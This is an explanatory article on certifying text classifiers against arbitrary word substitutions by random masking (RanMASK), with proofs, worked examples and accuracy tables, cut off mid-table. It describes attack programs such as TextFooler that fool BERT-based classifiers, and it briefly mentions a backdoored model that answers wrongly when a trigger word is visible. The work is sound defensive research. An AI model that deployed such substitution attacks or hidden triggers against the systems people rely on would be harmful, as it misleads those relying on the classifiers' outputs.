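# Certifying text classifiers against arbitrary word substitutions by random masking

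## What is guaranteed, and against whom

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sports, business or science for a news item. Neural networks classify ordinary text accurately, but changing one or two words can reverse the label even when a human reader would see no important difference. Random masking provably limits this weakness. The program makes many copies of the text, hides a random share of the words in each (often most of them), labels every copy and returns the most common label. If that label leads by enough, replacing up to d words with any other words cannot change the result. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, worked out this method for text under the name RanMASK.

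The paper opens with examples of single-word substitutions that change a classifier's label. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive. Replacing "worthwhile" with "w0rthwhile", spelled with a zero, turns the label negative. So does replacing only "spend" with "expend".

Attack programs find such changes automatically. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's labels and scores. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the score changes. Then it replaces words in order of influence, trying up to 50 near-synonyms for each, until the label changes. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, replacing 22% of the words on average.

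Small changes in wording can still alter the output of newer models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large language model that reverses its verdict on an airline's response to delayed flights when "thoughtful" is replaced with "polite". Random changes can also alter decisions, though an attacker who chooses the changes can do so more easily. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy random typos changed 16% of the decisions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 6% of those of a 9-billion-parameter model. *perturber* (2026) cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which changes that preserved meaning lowered language models' accuracy by up to 12%.

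### The attacker

The attacker takes a text of h words and replaces up to d of them, where d is the word budget. A replacement can be any string without spaces, such as a synonym, an antonym, a misspelling or a run of random letters. Hamming distance measures the change by counting the positions where two texts of equal length have different words. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" differ at the second and fourth positions, so their distance is 2. Changing one letter of a word counts as one replacement, just as swapping in a new word does, so a single guarantee can cover both misspellings and synonyms.

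The guarantee covers every text within distance d, so it holds regardless of what the attacker knows. The attacker may have the model's weights, query the model thousands of times or find the right words by luck. Zeng and colleagues' formal definition of an attack also requires the change to be imperceptible, so that a human would still choose the original label, but their proof doesn't use that condition. The guarantee therefore holds for gibberish as well as for well-chosen synonyms.

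There are too many altered texts to test them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight substitutes for each word and still counted a median of 10³¹ variants per film review. If a substitute can be any string, the number of variants has no upper limit, so only a proof can cover them all.

### Guarantees that rest on a synonym list

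Earlier guarantees for text kept the problem manageable by fixing the allowed substitutes in advance. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word, but only to a neighbour on a known list. They then computed, layer by layer through the network, the range of values that any combination of listed words could produce. If the whole range at the last layer gives the right label, no listed combination can cause an error. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaced that calculation with a vote over randomly swapped copies of the text, which allowed the use of large models such as BERT. It certified 87.35% of film reviews against an attacker who may swap every word for a listed synonym.

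Zeng and colleagues object that a defender does not control the attacker's list of substitutes. TextFooler draws on up to 50 candidates per word. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses no fixed list. It feeds the sentence to BERT and takes the substitutes that the model predicts for a given position in that context. Other programs misspell words, producing strings such as "w0rthwhile" that no thesaurus contains. Ye and colleagues left attacks from outside the list to future work. The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's list has nevertheless persisted. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, call access to the attacker's synonym set "often unrealistic in practice", but their own new guarantee still covers only a set of near neighbours that the defender has built.

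The objection is right about misspellings and generated substitutes, but RanMASK, which needs no synonym list, guarantees its predictions against only a small number of replacements. News items in AG News average 43 words, so TextFooler's 22% replacement rate comes to about nine words, while the best median guarantee that Zeng and colleagues reached on that collection is five. An attacker who replaces words throughout a text with mild synonyms can exceed five replacements using only words from the synonym list. Masking suits a defender who fears a few arbitrary changes, such as one filtering abusive messages whose senders disguise the abusive words.

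### Masked copies and the vote

Take the altered sentence "I truly like this movie", with a text length h of 5. Choose two words at random and put the symbol [MASK] in place of each. The result is a masked copy. It has three retained words (k = 3), and the masking rate, the share of words hidden, is 40%. A base classifier then labels the masked copy. Any model that accepts the symbol can serve, although it gives sensible answers only if its developers have trained it on masked texts. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the next step with five random draws and three possible labels:

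| Masked copy | Label from the base classifier |
| --- | --- |
| I [MASK] like [MASK] movie | positive |
| I truly [MASK] this [MASK] | negative |
| [MASK] truly like [MASK] movie | positive |
| I [MASK] [MASK] this movie | neutral |
| [MASK] truly like this [MASK] | positive |

The vote share p of a label is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random masked copy. From these five draws, we estimate it as 3/5 for positive and 1/5 for each of the other labels. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share, here positive. There are only ten ways to keep three of five words, so we could compute the exact shares. But there are 123,410 ways to keep four words of a 43-word news item, so in practice we estimate the shares from a random sample.

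In the first row, both replaced words are hidden. "I really like the movie" would yield the same masked copy, and so the same label. An attacker can influence only the copies in which a replaced word is visible, and the proof consists of counting them. In a sentence this short, nine out of ten copies show at least one of the two replaced words, which is far too many for a guarantee. The share is much smaller for longer texts with few retained words. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as easy to fool as any other when given the whole text.

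This construction comes from image recognition, where it is called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, repeatedly added Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to every pixel of an image and took the most probable label. Lecuyer and colleagues had already obtained a guarantee this way with PixelDP, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest one that the label probabilities alone can support. Their guarantee covers changes up to a limit on their combined size across all pixels. This measure does not carry over to words, because a word cannot be changed by a fraction. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead counted the changed pixels. Their method adds no noise. It keeps k random pixels and replaces the rest with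 a null symbol that matches no colour.

RanMASK masks words instead of pixels. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues posted the first preprint in May 2021, and *Computational Linguistics* published the final version under the same title in 2023. Texts vary in length, while images in a collection are usually the same size, so RanMASK fixes the masking rate rather than the number of words kept. BERT and related models are pretrained to predict the words behind the mask symbol, which helps them classify heavily masked text. RanMASK does not depend on such models, however, because smoothing can be applied to any classifier, as *Text-CRS* (2023) notes.

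### Radii and accuracies

The certified radius of a text is the largest word budget for which the guarantee holds. If the radius is 3, no replacement of three or fewer words changes the predicted label. Certified accuracy at budget d is the share of test texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least d. The median certified radius is the largest d at which certified accuracy is at least one half.

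Texts that the classifier mislabels count as failures in both measures. In an example from Levine and Feizi, which Zeng and colleagues repeat, a classifier gets two of five inputs wrong and certifies the other three at budgets of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is 60% at a budget of 1 and 40% at a budget of 2, so the median is 1. Leaving out the two errors would give a median of 2. The rule makes a large difference where errors are common. On ImageNet, an image-classification test with a thousand kinds of object, Levine and Feizi found a median of 16 pixels over all images and 33 over the 61% that their classifier labelled correctly.

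Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered texts. Robust accuracy is accuracy on texts that a particular attack program has altered. It is weaker evidence than a guarantee, because it shows only that one program failed to find a harmful change. Cohen and colleagues recall that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound in such tests. Jia and colleagues instead reserve "robust accuracy" for the share of texts that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack gives an upper bound on this share, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

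Their results show how far apart the bounds can lie. One network, trained specifically for certification, had 75.0% accuracy on film reviews under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy, so the ideal figure is known to within a percentage point. A second network, trained on ordinary reviews plus randomly altered ones, had 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy. Its ideal figure could be almost anywhere in between, since a better attack might lower the first number and a tighter proof might raise the second.

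Smoothing by ablation also leaves a gap of this kind. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 changed pixels, whereas the attack they ran needed a median of 31 to succeed. The same attack needed 9 against an unprotected network. Comparing the certified 8 with the measured 9 would understate the defence, because the 8 is guaranteed against any attack, including future ones, whereas the 9 is only the best result of one attack.

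### Outside the guarantee

A certified label can be wrong. The smoothed classifier may label a sarcastic review as positive with a large majority and a large certified radius. Researchers with a test set can count this as a failure because they know the true label, which a company filtering incoming messages does not. The certificate is still useful to the company because Hamming distance is symmetric. If a message arrives with a certified radius of 3 and someone replaced up to three of its words on the way, the original is within distance 3 of the message and would have received the same label.

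The guarantee also covers substitutions that change the correct label. Replacing "like" with "hate" in the five-word sentence makes it negative, but a classifier with a certified radius of 1 on that sentence would still answer "positive". Synonym lists avoid this problem to the extent that their entries really are synonyms. Masking cannot avoid it, because it covers every replacement regardless of meaning. The risk is greatest where one word decides the label, as in short expressions of sentiment, and smaller for news topics, where several words usually indicate the same label.

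Studies of whether attack programs preserve meaning have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Jin and colleagues reported that human judges found TextFooler's altered texts similar to the originals. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers whether single replacements from four attack programs preserved the meaning of a text fragment. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements scored above "somewhat agree". Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful ones alter the meaning. They attribute the disagreement between the studies to the question asked, since people who compare two long documents tend to overlook a few changed words. That explanation is plausible, and it weakens robust accuracy as a measure. A news item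 about football may still be a sports item after several odd substitutions, but robust accuracy treats the original label as correct in every case, including those where a careful reader would have changed it.

The word budget doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, because they shift every later word to a new position. Even a space typed inside a word does this, since it splits the word in two. Zeng and colleagues sketch an extension to insertions but acknowledge that RanMASK offers no guarantee against deletions. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies against both by randomly deleting pieces of the text instead of masking them.

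## Why masking limits what replaced words can do

If few enough masked copies show a replaced word, their votes cannot change the result. Levine and Feizi proved this for pixels, and the same argument applies to words.

### The copies that stay the same

The original text x and the altered text x′ both have h words and differ in at most d positions. We leave the same k positions visible in both texts and mask the rest, choosing the visible positions at random so that every set of k is equally likely.

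If the set of unmasked positions contains no replaced position, the masked copies of x and x′ are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label. If the set contains at least one replaced position, we call the copies exposed. Exposed copies differ, and the proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier labels them.

Now pick any label, and let p(x) and p(x′) be its vote shares on the two texts. Each share is a sum of two parts:

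p(x) = P(x's copy gets the label and is not exposed) + P(x's copy gets the label and is exposed)

p(x′) = P(x′'s copy gets the label and is not exposed) + P(x′'s copy gets the label and is exposed)

The parts for unexposed copies are equal, because those copies are identical. They cancel when we subtract one line from the other, leaving only the parts for exposed copies. Each of these is at least 0. Each is also at most Δ, the probability that a random copy is exposed, since "gets the label and is exposed" cannot be likelier than "is exposed". Two numbers between 0 and Δ differ by at most Δ, so

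|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ Δ.

This holds for every label at once. It also holds if we average probabilities instead of counting votes, because a probability, like a single vote, lies between 0 and 1.

Only the proof pairs the copies. When run, the program needs just one of the two texts, because a vote share depends only on the text, the base classifier and the rule for drawing positions.

For the certificates to hold, that rule must ignore the words and draw masks uniformly. Zeng and colleagues also tried a variant in which a language model scores each word and the program masks improbable words more often, on the theory that an attacker probably put them there. This raised robust accuracy against attack programs on SST2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. But the proof does not cover this variant, because replacing one word changes the scores of the words around it, which changes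 the odds of every mask. Even the copies that hide the replaced word can then shift the vote shares.

### Counting the exposed copies

Let C(h, k) be the number of ways to choose k positions out of h. If the attacker has replaced exactly d words, h − d positions are untouched, and C(h−d, k) of the possible sets lie entirely among them. All the other sets give exposed copies. Therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k).

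If fewer than d words are replaced, fewer masked copies show a replaced word, so the value for d is also an upper bound for smaller attacks. For the five-word sentence about the movie, the formula gives 1 − 1/10, which matches the nine in ten copies counted earlier.

We can get the same number by picking the visible words one at a time. With 43 words, five of them replaced and four visible, the first visible word is untouched with probability 38/43, the next with probability 37/42, then 36/41 and 35/40. The product is 0.598, so Δ is 0.402.

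Zeng and colleagues overcount the possible masked copies in their example of a 20-word text with five words masked. They multiply 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 to get 1,860,480, but the order of the positions doesn't matter, so this counts each set of five positions 120 times. The correct number is 15,504. The error doesn't affect their formula for Δ. Notation also differs between the original papers. Levine and Feizi write d for the length of the input and ρ for the number of changed pixels, while Zeng and colleagues use ρ for the masking rate.

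The bound holds whatever words the attacker substitutes, including the mask symbol. Whether a copy is exposed depends only on positions, and the bound already assumes the worst possible label on every exposed copy. Vocabulary size does not matter either, even if it is infinite, because it does not change the number of position sets. The program must mask whole words before the language model's tokenizer splits them into smaller pieces. Otherwise a long misspelling could add positions and change h.

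### From the bound to a certificate

The largest vote share is p₁ and the runner-up's is p₂. Levine and Feizi give two conditions under which no attack within the budget can change the answer. They adapted one from Cohen and colleagues' work on Gaussian noise and the other from Lecuyer and colleagues' PixelDP.

The majority condition is

p₁ − Δ > 1/2.

If it holds, the top label keeps more than half of the votes after any permitted attack, so no other label can have as many.

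The margin condition is

p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ.

Here the top label's probability may fall below half. The label still stays on top if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2Δ, because its probability can drop by at most Δ and the runner-up's can rise by at most Δ.

With two labels, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the two conditions are the same. With more labels, the margin condition is easier to meet, provided we know the exact shares. For example, a 43-word news item with four visible words per copy might have vote shares of 0.80, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 for the four topics. The majority condition allows a Δ of up to 0.30, which is enough for three replaced words. The top label leads by 0.72, so the margin condition allows a Δ of up to half that, 0.36, which is enough for four. The difference matters most when the votes against the top label are split among several labels. With shares of 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15,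 the margin condition certifies one replaced word and the majority condition certifies none.

In practice the shares are estimated from a random sample of copies. The majority condition then needs only a lower bound on one share, but the margin condition also needs upper bounds on all the others, and all these bounds must hold at once. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020; not the group that certified synonym lists) divide the permitted error probability equally among the labels. With four news topics and a total error of 5%, each bound may fail at most 1.25% of the time. Bounds that fail less often are looser, which can cancel the margin condition's advantage.

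In experiments on images, bounding every label's share gave higher certified accuracy than the simpler method of bounding the top share from below and giving all the rest to the runner-up, which amounts to the majority condition. Both methods used 100,000 copies per image and a total error of 0.1%. With five changed pixels, bounding every label raised certified accuracy from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's thousand labels left each bound an error of only one in a million. With only a few thousand copies, the bounds would be much wider and the simpler method could do better. A defender who computes both certificates and reports the larger radius must also divide the permitted error between them, or the chance of a false certificate can be up to twice the stated one.

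### A news item of 43 words

Masking 90% of the words in an AG News item of average length would leave 4.3 words visible. Zeng and colleagues round to the nearest whole number, so k is 4. The table shows how many of the 123,410 possible copies contain at least one visible replaced word when an attacker replaces d words, and the vote share that the top label needs under the majority condition.

| Replaced words (d) | Exposed copies | Δ | Top vote share must exceed |
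| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11,480 | 0.093 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 22,140 | 0.179 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 32,020 | 0.259 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 41,159 | 0.334 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 49,595 | 0.402 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 57,365 | 0.465 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 64,505 | 0.523 | not possible |

Each additional replaced word exposes fewer new copies than the last, because many of the copies that show it already show another replaced word. The first exposes 11,480 copies, and the seventh adds 7,140. The share of copies that must receive the predicted label still soon approaches 1. For a radius of 6, at most 4,339 of the 123,410 copies can receive a different label.

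Masking cannot certify a prediction against seven replaced words, however well the base classifier performs. Even if the classifier labels every copy correctly, the attacker still controls 52.3% of the votes, and the remaining 47.7% are not a majority. The margin condition doesn't help, because it requires a lead above 1.045 and no lead can be larger than 1.

No text can be certified once Δ reaches one half. Gaussian noise on images has no such limit. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* that if every noisy copy of an image gets the same label, the certified radius is in principle infinite. This is because the noise can turn the original image into any other image, if only with a tiny probability. Masking never turns one word into another, so an exposed copy of the altered text may be one that the original text could never produce.

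The largest possible radius can depend on how the number of visible words is rounded. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which certifies classifiers by deleting random pieces of their input, uses masking as a baseline and rounds this number up. For the same 43 words with 90% masked, k is therefore 5. Δ is then 0.479 for five replaced words and 0.547 for six, so the largest possible radius is 5.

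### Masking each word independently

RanMASK keeps exactly k words. A program could instead decide separately for each word whether to hide it, with a probability equal to the masking rate. The number of visible words then varies from copy to copy. The proof goes through as before, and Δ becomes simpler. All d replaced words are hidden with probability (masking rate)^d, so

Δ = 1 − (masking rate)^d.

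Text length no longer appears in this version, which Scholten and colleagues use for graph neural networks. These models classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, by passing information along the links. Scholten and colleagues mask the features of whole items the way RanMASK masks words.

For the same average number of visible words and any d above 1, they prove that this Δ is smaller than the one for a fixed count. If exactly four of 43 words are visible and one replaced word is hidden, the four visible words must be among the other 42, so each of those is slightly more likely to be visible. With independent masking, hiding one word doesn't change the chances for the others. At a masking rate of 39/43, which also leaves four words visible on average, Δ is 0.323, 0.386, 0.443 and 0.495 for four, five, six and seven replaced words. The last figure is just under one half,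 so a radius of 7 is possible in theory for a text with a vote share above 0.995.

But independent masking sometimes hides the whole text. For 43 words at this rate, 1.5% of copies contain only mask symbols. The base classifier has to give all of these copies the same label, whatever the text was about. If that label is "world", items on other topics, such as sports, can get at most 98.5% of the votes for their correct label, so only world items could reach a radius of 7.

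The problem is much worse for short texts. Scholten and colleagues illustrate the advantage of independent masking with ten items, of which one is visible on average. Independent masking then allows a radius of 6, while a fixed count allows only 4. In a ten-word text, however, 35% of the copies would be blank. If the correct label differs from the label for blank copies, its vote share could be at most 0.651, which is enough for a radius of 1. With exactly one visible word per copy, the same text could reach a radius of 4. The problem is smaller for graphs, because the links remain visible when the features are hidden.

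For long texts, the two masking methods give nearly the same Δ. With 430 words, 40 of them visible, and seven replaced, Δ is 0.498 for a fixed count and 0.495 for independent masking. The formula still has to match the method the program uses. Applying the simpler formula for independent masking to copies with a fixed count would understate Δ, and in the 43-word example it would make certification against seven replaced words appear possible when it is not.

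### Whether a better proof could certify more

The bound assumes that an attack can change the classifier's answer on every exposed copy, although real classifiers do not change their answer each time they see an odd word. No tighter bound can be proved from the vote shares alone, because we can construct a base classifier for which an attack achieves exactly the change that the bound allows.

Take the 43-word item again and choose six positions for the attacker to replace. Suppose the smoothed classifier returns "sports" with a vote share of 96%, which is 118,474 of the 123,410 copies. This falls just short of the 96.5% needed for a radius of 6. Build the base classifier as follows:

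- It labels all 57,365 exposed copies of the original text "sports".
- Of the 66,045 copies that hide all six positions, it labels 61,109 "sports" and the other 4,936 "business".
- It labels every exposed copy of the altered text "business".

These rules do not conflict, because exposed copies of the two texts contain different words. On the original text, "sports" gets 57,365 plus 61,109 votes, which is the required 118,474. On the altered text, "sports" keeps only the 61,109 votes from unexposed copies, or 49.5%, and "business" wins with 62,301. The vote share of "sports" has fallen by exactly Δ. Someone who knows only that "sports" had 96% of the votes cannot rule out this classifier, so they cannot certify the prediction against replacing six words.

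Such a classifier is artificial, but a model with a backdoor would behave in nearly the same way. An attacker has secretly trained such a model to answer "business" whenever a certain trigger word is visible.

Levine and Feizi did not examine whether their bound could be improved. Jia and colleagues gave a general proof that, for any number of changes above the certified radius, there is a base classifier that fits the known bounds on the vote shares and for which the top label loses or ties. Their result uses the margin condition and is exact for a classifier that returns a single label. They leave open whether the radius could be larger by one for a classifier that returns several top labels.

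The proof relies mainly on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that finds the worst case by ranking inputs by how much more likely they are under one distribution than under another. Masking makes this ranking simple because a masked copy can come only from the original text, only from the altered text, or from both with equal probability. Unlike Gaussian noise, masking produces no intermediate cases, so the certificate needs only a count of copies.

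Jia and colleagues found one small improvement. A vote share is always a whole number of copies divided by C(h, k), so we can round a lower bound up to the next possible value, and an upper bound down. In a five-word sentence with three visible words, a lower bound of 0.71 becomes 0.8. For 43 words and four visible, the gain is less than 0.00001. They found that rounding made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Where rounding would help, there are so few copies that a program can label all of them and compute the shares exactly.

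In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues define the tight lower bound as the lowest vote share the top label can receive across all altered inputs within the radius and all base classifiers with the observed vote share on the original input. They do not compute it for their own deletion method, because insertions and deletions make the set of altered inputs too complicated, and they describe the bound they prove instead as loose. For masking, they restate Levine and Feizi's bound without proving it tight, so the evidence for tightness is Jia and colleagues' proof.

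They also prove that, for attacks that only replace items, deletion has a "tighter" certificate than masking when both hide the same share of the input and the top label has the same vote share. This is consistent with the masking bound being tight, because the two certificates apply to different smoothed classifiers. Their deletion method deletes each item independently, and its lower bound on the vote share after an attack is p − 1 + (deletion rate)^d. Masking each item independently gives the same bound, so the advantage they prove comes from independent draws and from rounding k up in the masking version, not from deletion itself.

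### Information that would allow a larger radius

Certifying a larger radius requires knowing more than the vote shares. Jia and colleagues suggest using information about the base classifier, and the constructed example indicates which information would help.

In that example, all 4,936 votes for "business" came from copies that hid the six replaced positions. Suppose instead that they all came from copies that showed at least one of them. Then all 66,045 unexposed copies, 53.5% of the total, vote "sports", and the attacker cannot change those votes. A 96% vote share would then be enough to certify against changes at those six positions, although a full certificate would need a similar result for every other set of six. RanMASK's position factor β, the vote share among only the copies that show a replaced position, is an attempt to use information about which copies cast which votes. It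 cannot raise the limit of six replaced words, because with seven the unexposed copies are a minority even if they all agree.

Getting past the ceiling would require a limit on how the base classifier reacts to the replaced words it can see. If we could prove that a single visible replaced word never changes the label, only copies with two or more would count. For seven replaced words in the 43-word item, that is 14,525 copies, and the change bound would drop from 0.523 to 0.118. Ordinary classifiers don't meet this condition, since replacing "worthwhile" with "w0rthwhile" was enough to turn BERT's label negative. Zeng and colleagues argue that seeing only some of an attacker's words is often not enough to fool the classifier. They base this on preliminary experiments, which can support an expectation about typical attacks but not a guarantee against all of them.

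Scholten and colleagues use the structure of the model to obtain larger radii. In a graph neural network, an item can influence another only through a chain of links, so they randomly delete links as well as mask features. In one experiment, they deleted links at a rate of 31% and masked features at a rate of 79.4%. At these rates, an attacked item two links away, with a single path to the target, can influence it with a probability of about 0.10, compared with 0.21 with masking alone. The largest number of such items that a certificate could cover therefore rises from three to six. They also cite earlier work that tightened smoothing guarantees using information about a model's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input.

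The structure of BERT-based text classifiers does not by itself allow a similar saving, because their attention layers connect every visible word to every other, leaving no long chains of links for the program to cut.

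## Choosing how many words to mask

With an ordinary text classifier, the masking rate is the defender's main control over the certified radius. Raising it means fewer masked copies leave a replaced word visible, so the change bound Δ shrinks and the same vote share certifies more replacements. But the base classifier also has less text to work with in each copy, so it makes more mistakes and the correct label's vote share falls.

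### The ceiling for each masking rate

Because no certificate is possible once Δ reaches one half, the masking rate limits the radius before anyone has trained a classifier. In a very long text, Δ is close to its value for independent masking, 1 − r^d, where r is the masking rate. It stays below one half as long as

r^d > 1/2.

At 90% masking, 0.9⁶ is 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is 0.478, so the radius can be at most six words. At 50% masking, a single replaced word shows in half of the copies, which is too many to certify even one substitution. The table gives the largest possible radius for texts of three lengths, rounding the number of visible words to the nearest whole number as RanMASK does.

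| Masking rate | Very long text | 43 words | 20 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Halving the visible share, from 20% to 10% or from 10% to 5%, roughly doubles the ceiling for long texts.

Short texts have lower ceilings for two reasons, and 43 words at 80% masking show both. Suppose the attacker replaces three words. In a very long text, all three stay hidden with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. In a short text, the fixed count of visible words makes this slightly less likely. If exactly 20% of the words, or 8.6, could be visible, the probability would be 0.503. But the program has to round 8.6 up to 9, and the probability becomes

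34/43 × 33/42 × 32/41 = 0.485.

That makes Δ 0.515, so the ceiling is 2 instead of 3. Rounding down to eight words would have kept it at 3.

Rounding also explains the "0 or 1" in the table. Half of 43 is 21.5. If a program rounds this down to 21, Δ is 0.488 for one replaced word, so a radius of 1 is possible in theory for a label with more than 98.8% of the votes.

Zeng and colleagues consider the effect of length on Δ negligible for sentences of more than ten words. They say the differences are below 0.04 when at least three words are replaced and at least three are visible. Rounding the number of visible words can cause a larger difference. At 90% masking, each copy of a 34-word text has three visible words, while each copy of a 36-word text has four. With three replaced words, Δ is 0.249 for the shorter text, whose ceiling is 6, and 0.305 for the longer text, whose ceiling is 5.

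Near the largest radius that a masking rate permits, the vote has to be almost unanimous. For a radius of 3 in a very long text, the top label needs more than 98.8% of the votes at 80% masking, 77.1% at 90% and 64.3% at 95%. A defender who needs a radius of 3 therefore has good reason to try masking rates well above the lowest one that permits it.

The RanMASK paper reports a median radius of 1 word at 40% masking, but the largest radius that can be certified at that rate is 0. The paper's certification procedure can return a radius one word too large, so the radii below come from later runs. Zeng and colleagues also tested RanMASK against attack programs on film reviews at 30% masking, where the bound provides no guarantee.

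### What the base classifier loses

Zeng and colleagues trained a separate base classifier for each masking rate, starting from RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They measured clean accuracy on 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 film-review sentences from SST2.

| Masking rate | News topics (AG News) | Sentiment (SST2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | not given | 92.4% |
| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
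| 50% | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 85.8% | not given |

Unprotected RoBERTa classifiers were about 94% accurate on both collections. On news, masking 70% of the words did not measurably reduce accuracy, and masking 90% reduced it by about three percentage points. On sentiment, masking 60% reduced accuracy by ten points, and at 90% it was no better than random guessing between the two labels.

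Light masking can even improve accuracy. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, masking 30% of the words raised it from 91.5% to about 93%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that masking stops the model from relying on words that have little to do with the label.

They attribute the gap between the two tasks to the number of words that indicate the label. A news item about football may contain a dozen words that indicate sport, and a few usually remain after masking. But the sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words. In their example, "love" is the only positive word in an otherwise neutral text. When more than 50% of the words are masked, most copies no longer contain "love", so the correct label may lose the vote.

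That last step assumes that the copies without "love" mostly get the wrong label. If the base classifier guesses on them and is right half the time, the correct label's vote share at 90% masking is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. The smoothed classifier still answers correctly, but Δ for one replaced word is 0.10, which is too large to certify the answer against even a single replacement.

We can work out roughly how many such cue words a certificate needs. Suppose that a long text has m of them, that one visible cue is enough for the correct label, and that copies without any cue always get a wrong label. The correct label's vote share is then 1 − r^m. Putting this and Δ = 1 − r^d into the majority condition gives

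r^d − r^m > 1/2.

The first term is the share of copies that hide every replaced word, and the second is the share that hide every cue. Both grow with the masking rate, so an intermediate rate is best, and that rate depends on the radius. For a radius of 1, five cues are enough at 60% or 70% masking, but 90% masking requires nine. For a radius of 3, the text needs 20 cues at 80% masking, 14 at 90% and 21 at 95%.

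The assumption about copies without a cue is pessimistic. If the classifier gets half of them right, fewer cues are enough for a radius of 1, but one or two are still too few at any masking rate. Many sentences in SST2 probably have only one or two.

A shortage of cues cannot fully explain the 49.6% accuracy at 90% masking, however, because a vote over many masked copies can produce a good answer from weak evidence. On AG News items of 11 to 20 words, 90% masking leaves only one or two words visible per copy, yet RanMASK still labelled 80.0% of the items correctly. An accuracy of 49.6% is about chance level, which suggests that the base classifier learned nothing, and Zeng and colleagues report that they could not train a model on SST2 at masking rates of 90% or more.

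Clean accuracy also understates the damage from masking, because the vote can stay correct while its margin shrinks. Levine and Feizi measured both on CIFAR-10, where each image has 1,024 pixels. The base classifier's accuracy on single masked copies, which is the average vote share of the correct label, fell by more than 25 points, from 83.2% with 150 visible pixels to 57.7% with 25. The smoothed classifier's accuracy fell by only 17 points, from 85.2% to 68.4%. A defender who tracks only clean accuracy will therefore notice the damage to the certificates late.

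### A radius that rises and then falls

Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show the two effects most clearly. Each image has 784 pixels, and the researchers trained and tested a classifier for 20 different numbers of visible pixels. The table shows some of these, with the ceiling that follows from Δ.

| Visible pixels (k) | Accuracy | Ceiling | Median certified radius |
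| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32.3% | 101 | none |
| 10 | 74.9% | 52 | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 26 | 3 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 17 | 7 |
| 40 | 96.3% | 13 | 8 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 11 | 8 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 8 | 7 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 5 | 4 |

With very few visible pixels, the ceiling is high, but the base classifier is too inaccurate to come near it. Each additional visible pixel makes the classifier much more accurate, and the radius grows. The median radius peaks at 8 pixels with 40 to 45 pixels visible, or about 94% to 95% of the image masked. Beyond that, Δ keeps growing, but the classifier can improve only a little because it already labels most copies correctly. With 60 or more visible pixels, the median radius is only one pixel below the ceiling.

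The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, where the median was 6 pixels with 25 visible, 7 with 50 or 75, and 4 with 150. On ImageNet, the median was 0 with 500 visible pixels, 16 with 1,000, and 11 with 2,000. It was 0 with 500 because the classifier labelled only 52.75% of the pictures correctly. Among pictures with a certificate for the correct label, the median falls as more pixels are visible, from 63 to 33 to 16.

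### Certified radii on text

*CERT-ED* provides the most useful figures for text. It reran RanMASK as a baseline at three masking rates, again with RoBERTa, and certified every text in five test sets at 95% confidence, using 4,000 masked copies of each text. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the median certified radius.

| Task | Average words | Unprotected | 80% masked | 90% masked | 95% masked |
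| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 92.4%, 4 | 88.9%, 4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 90.2%, 1 | 86.9%, 2 | 50.0%, 2 |
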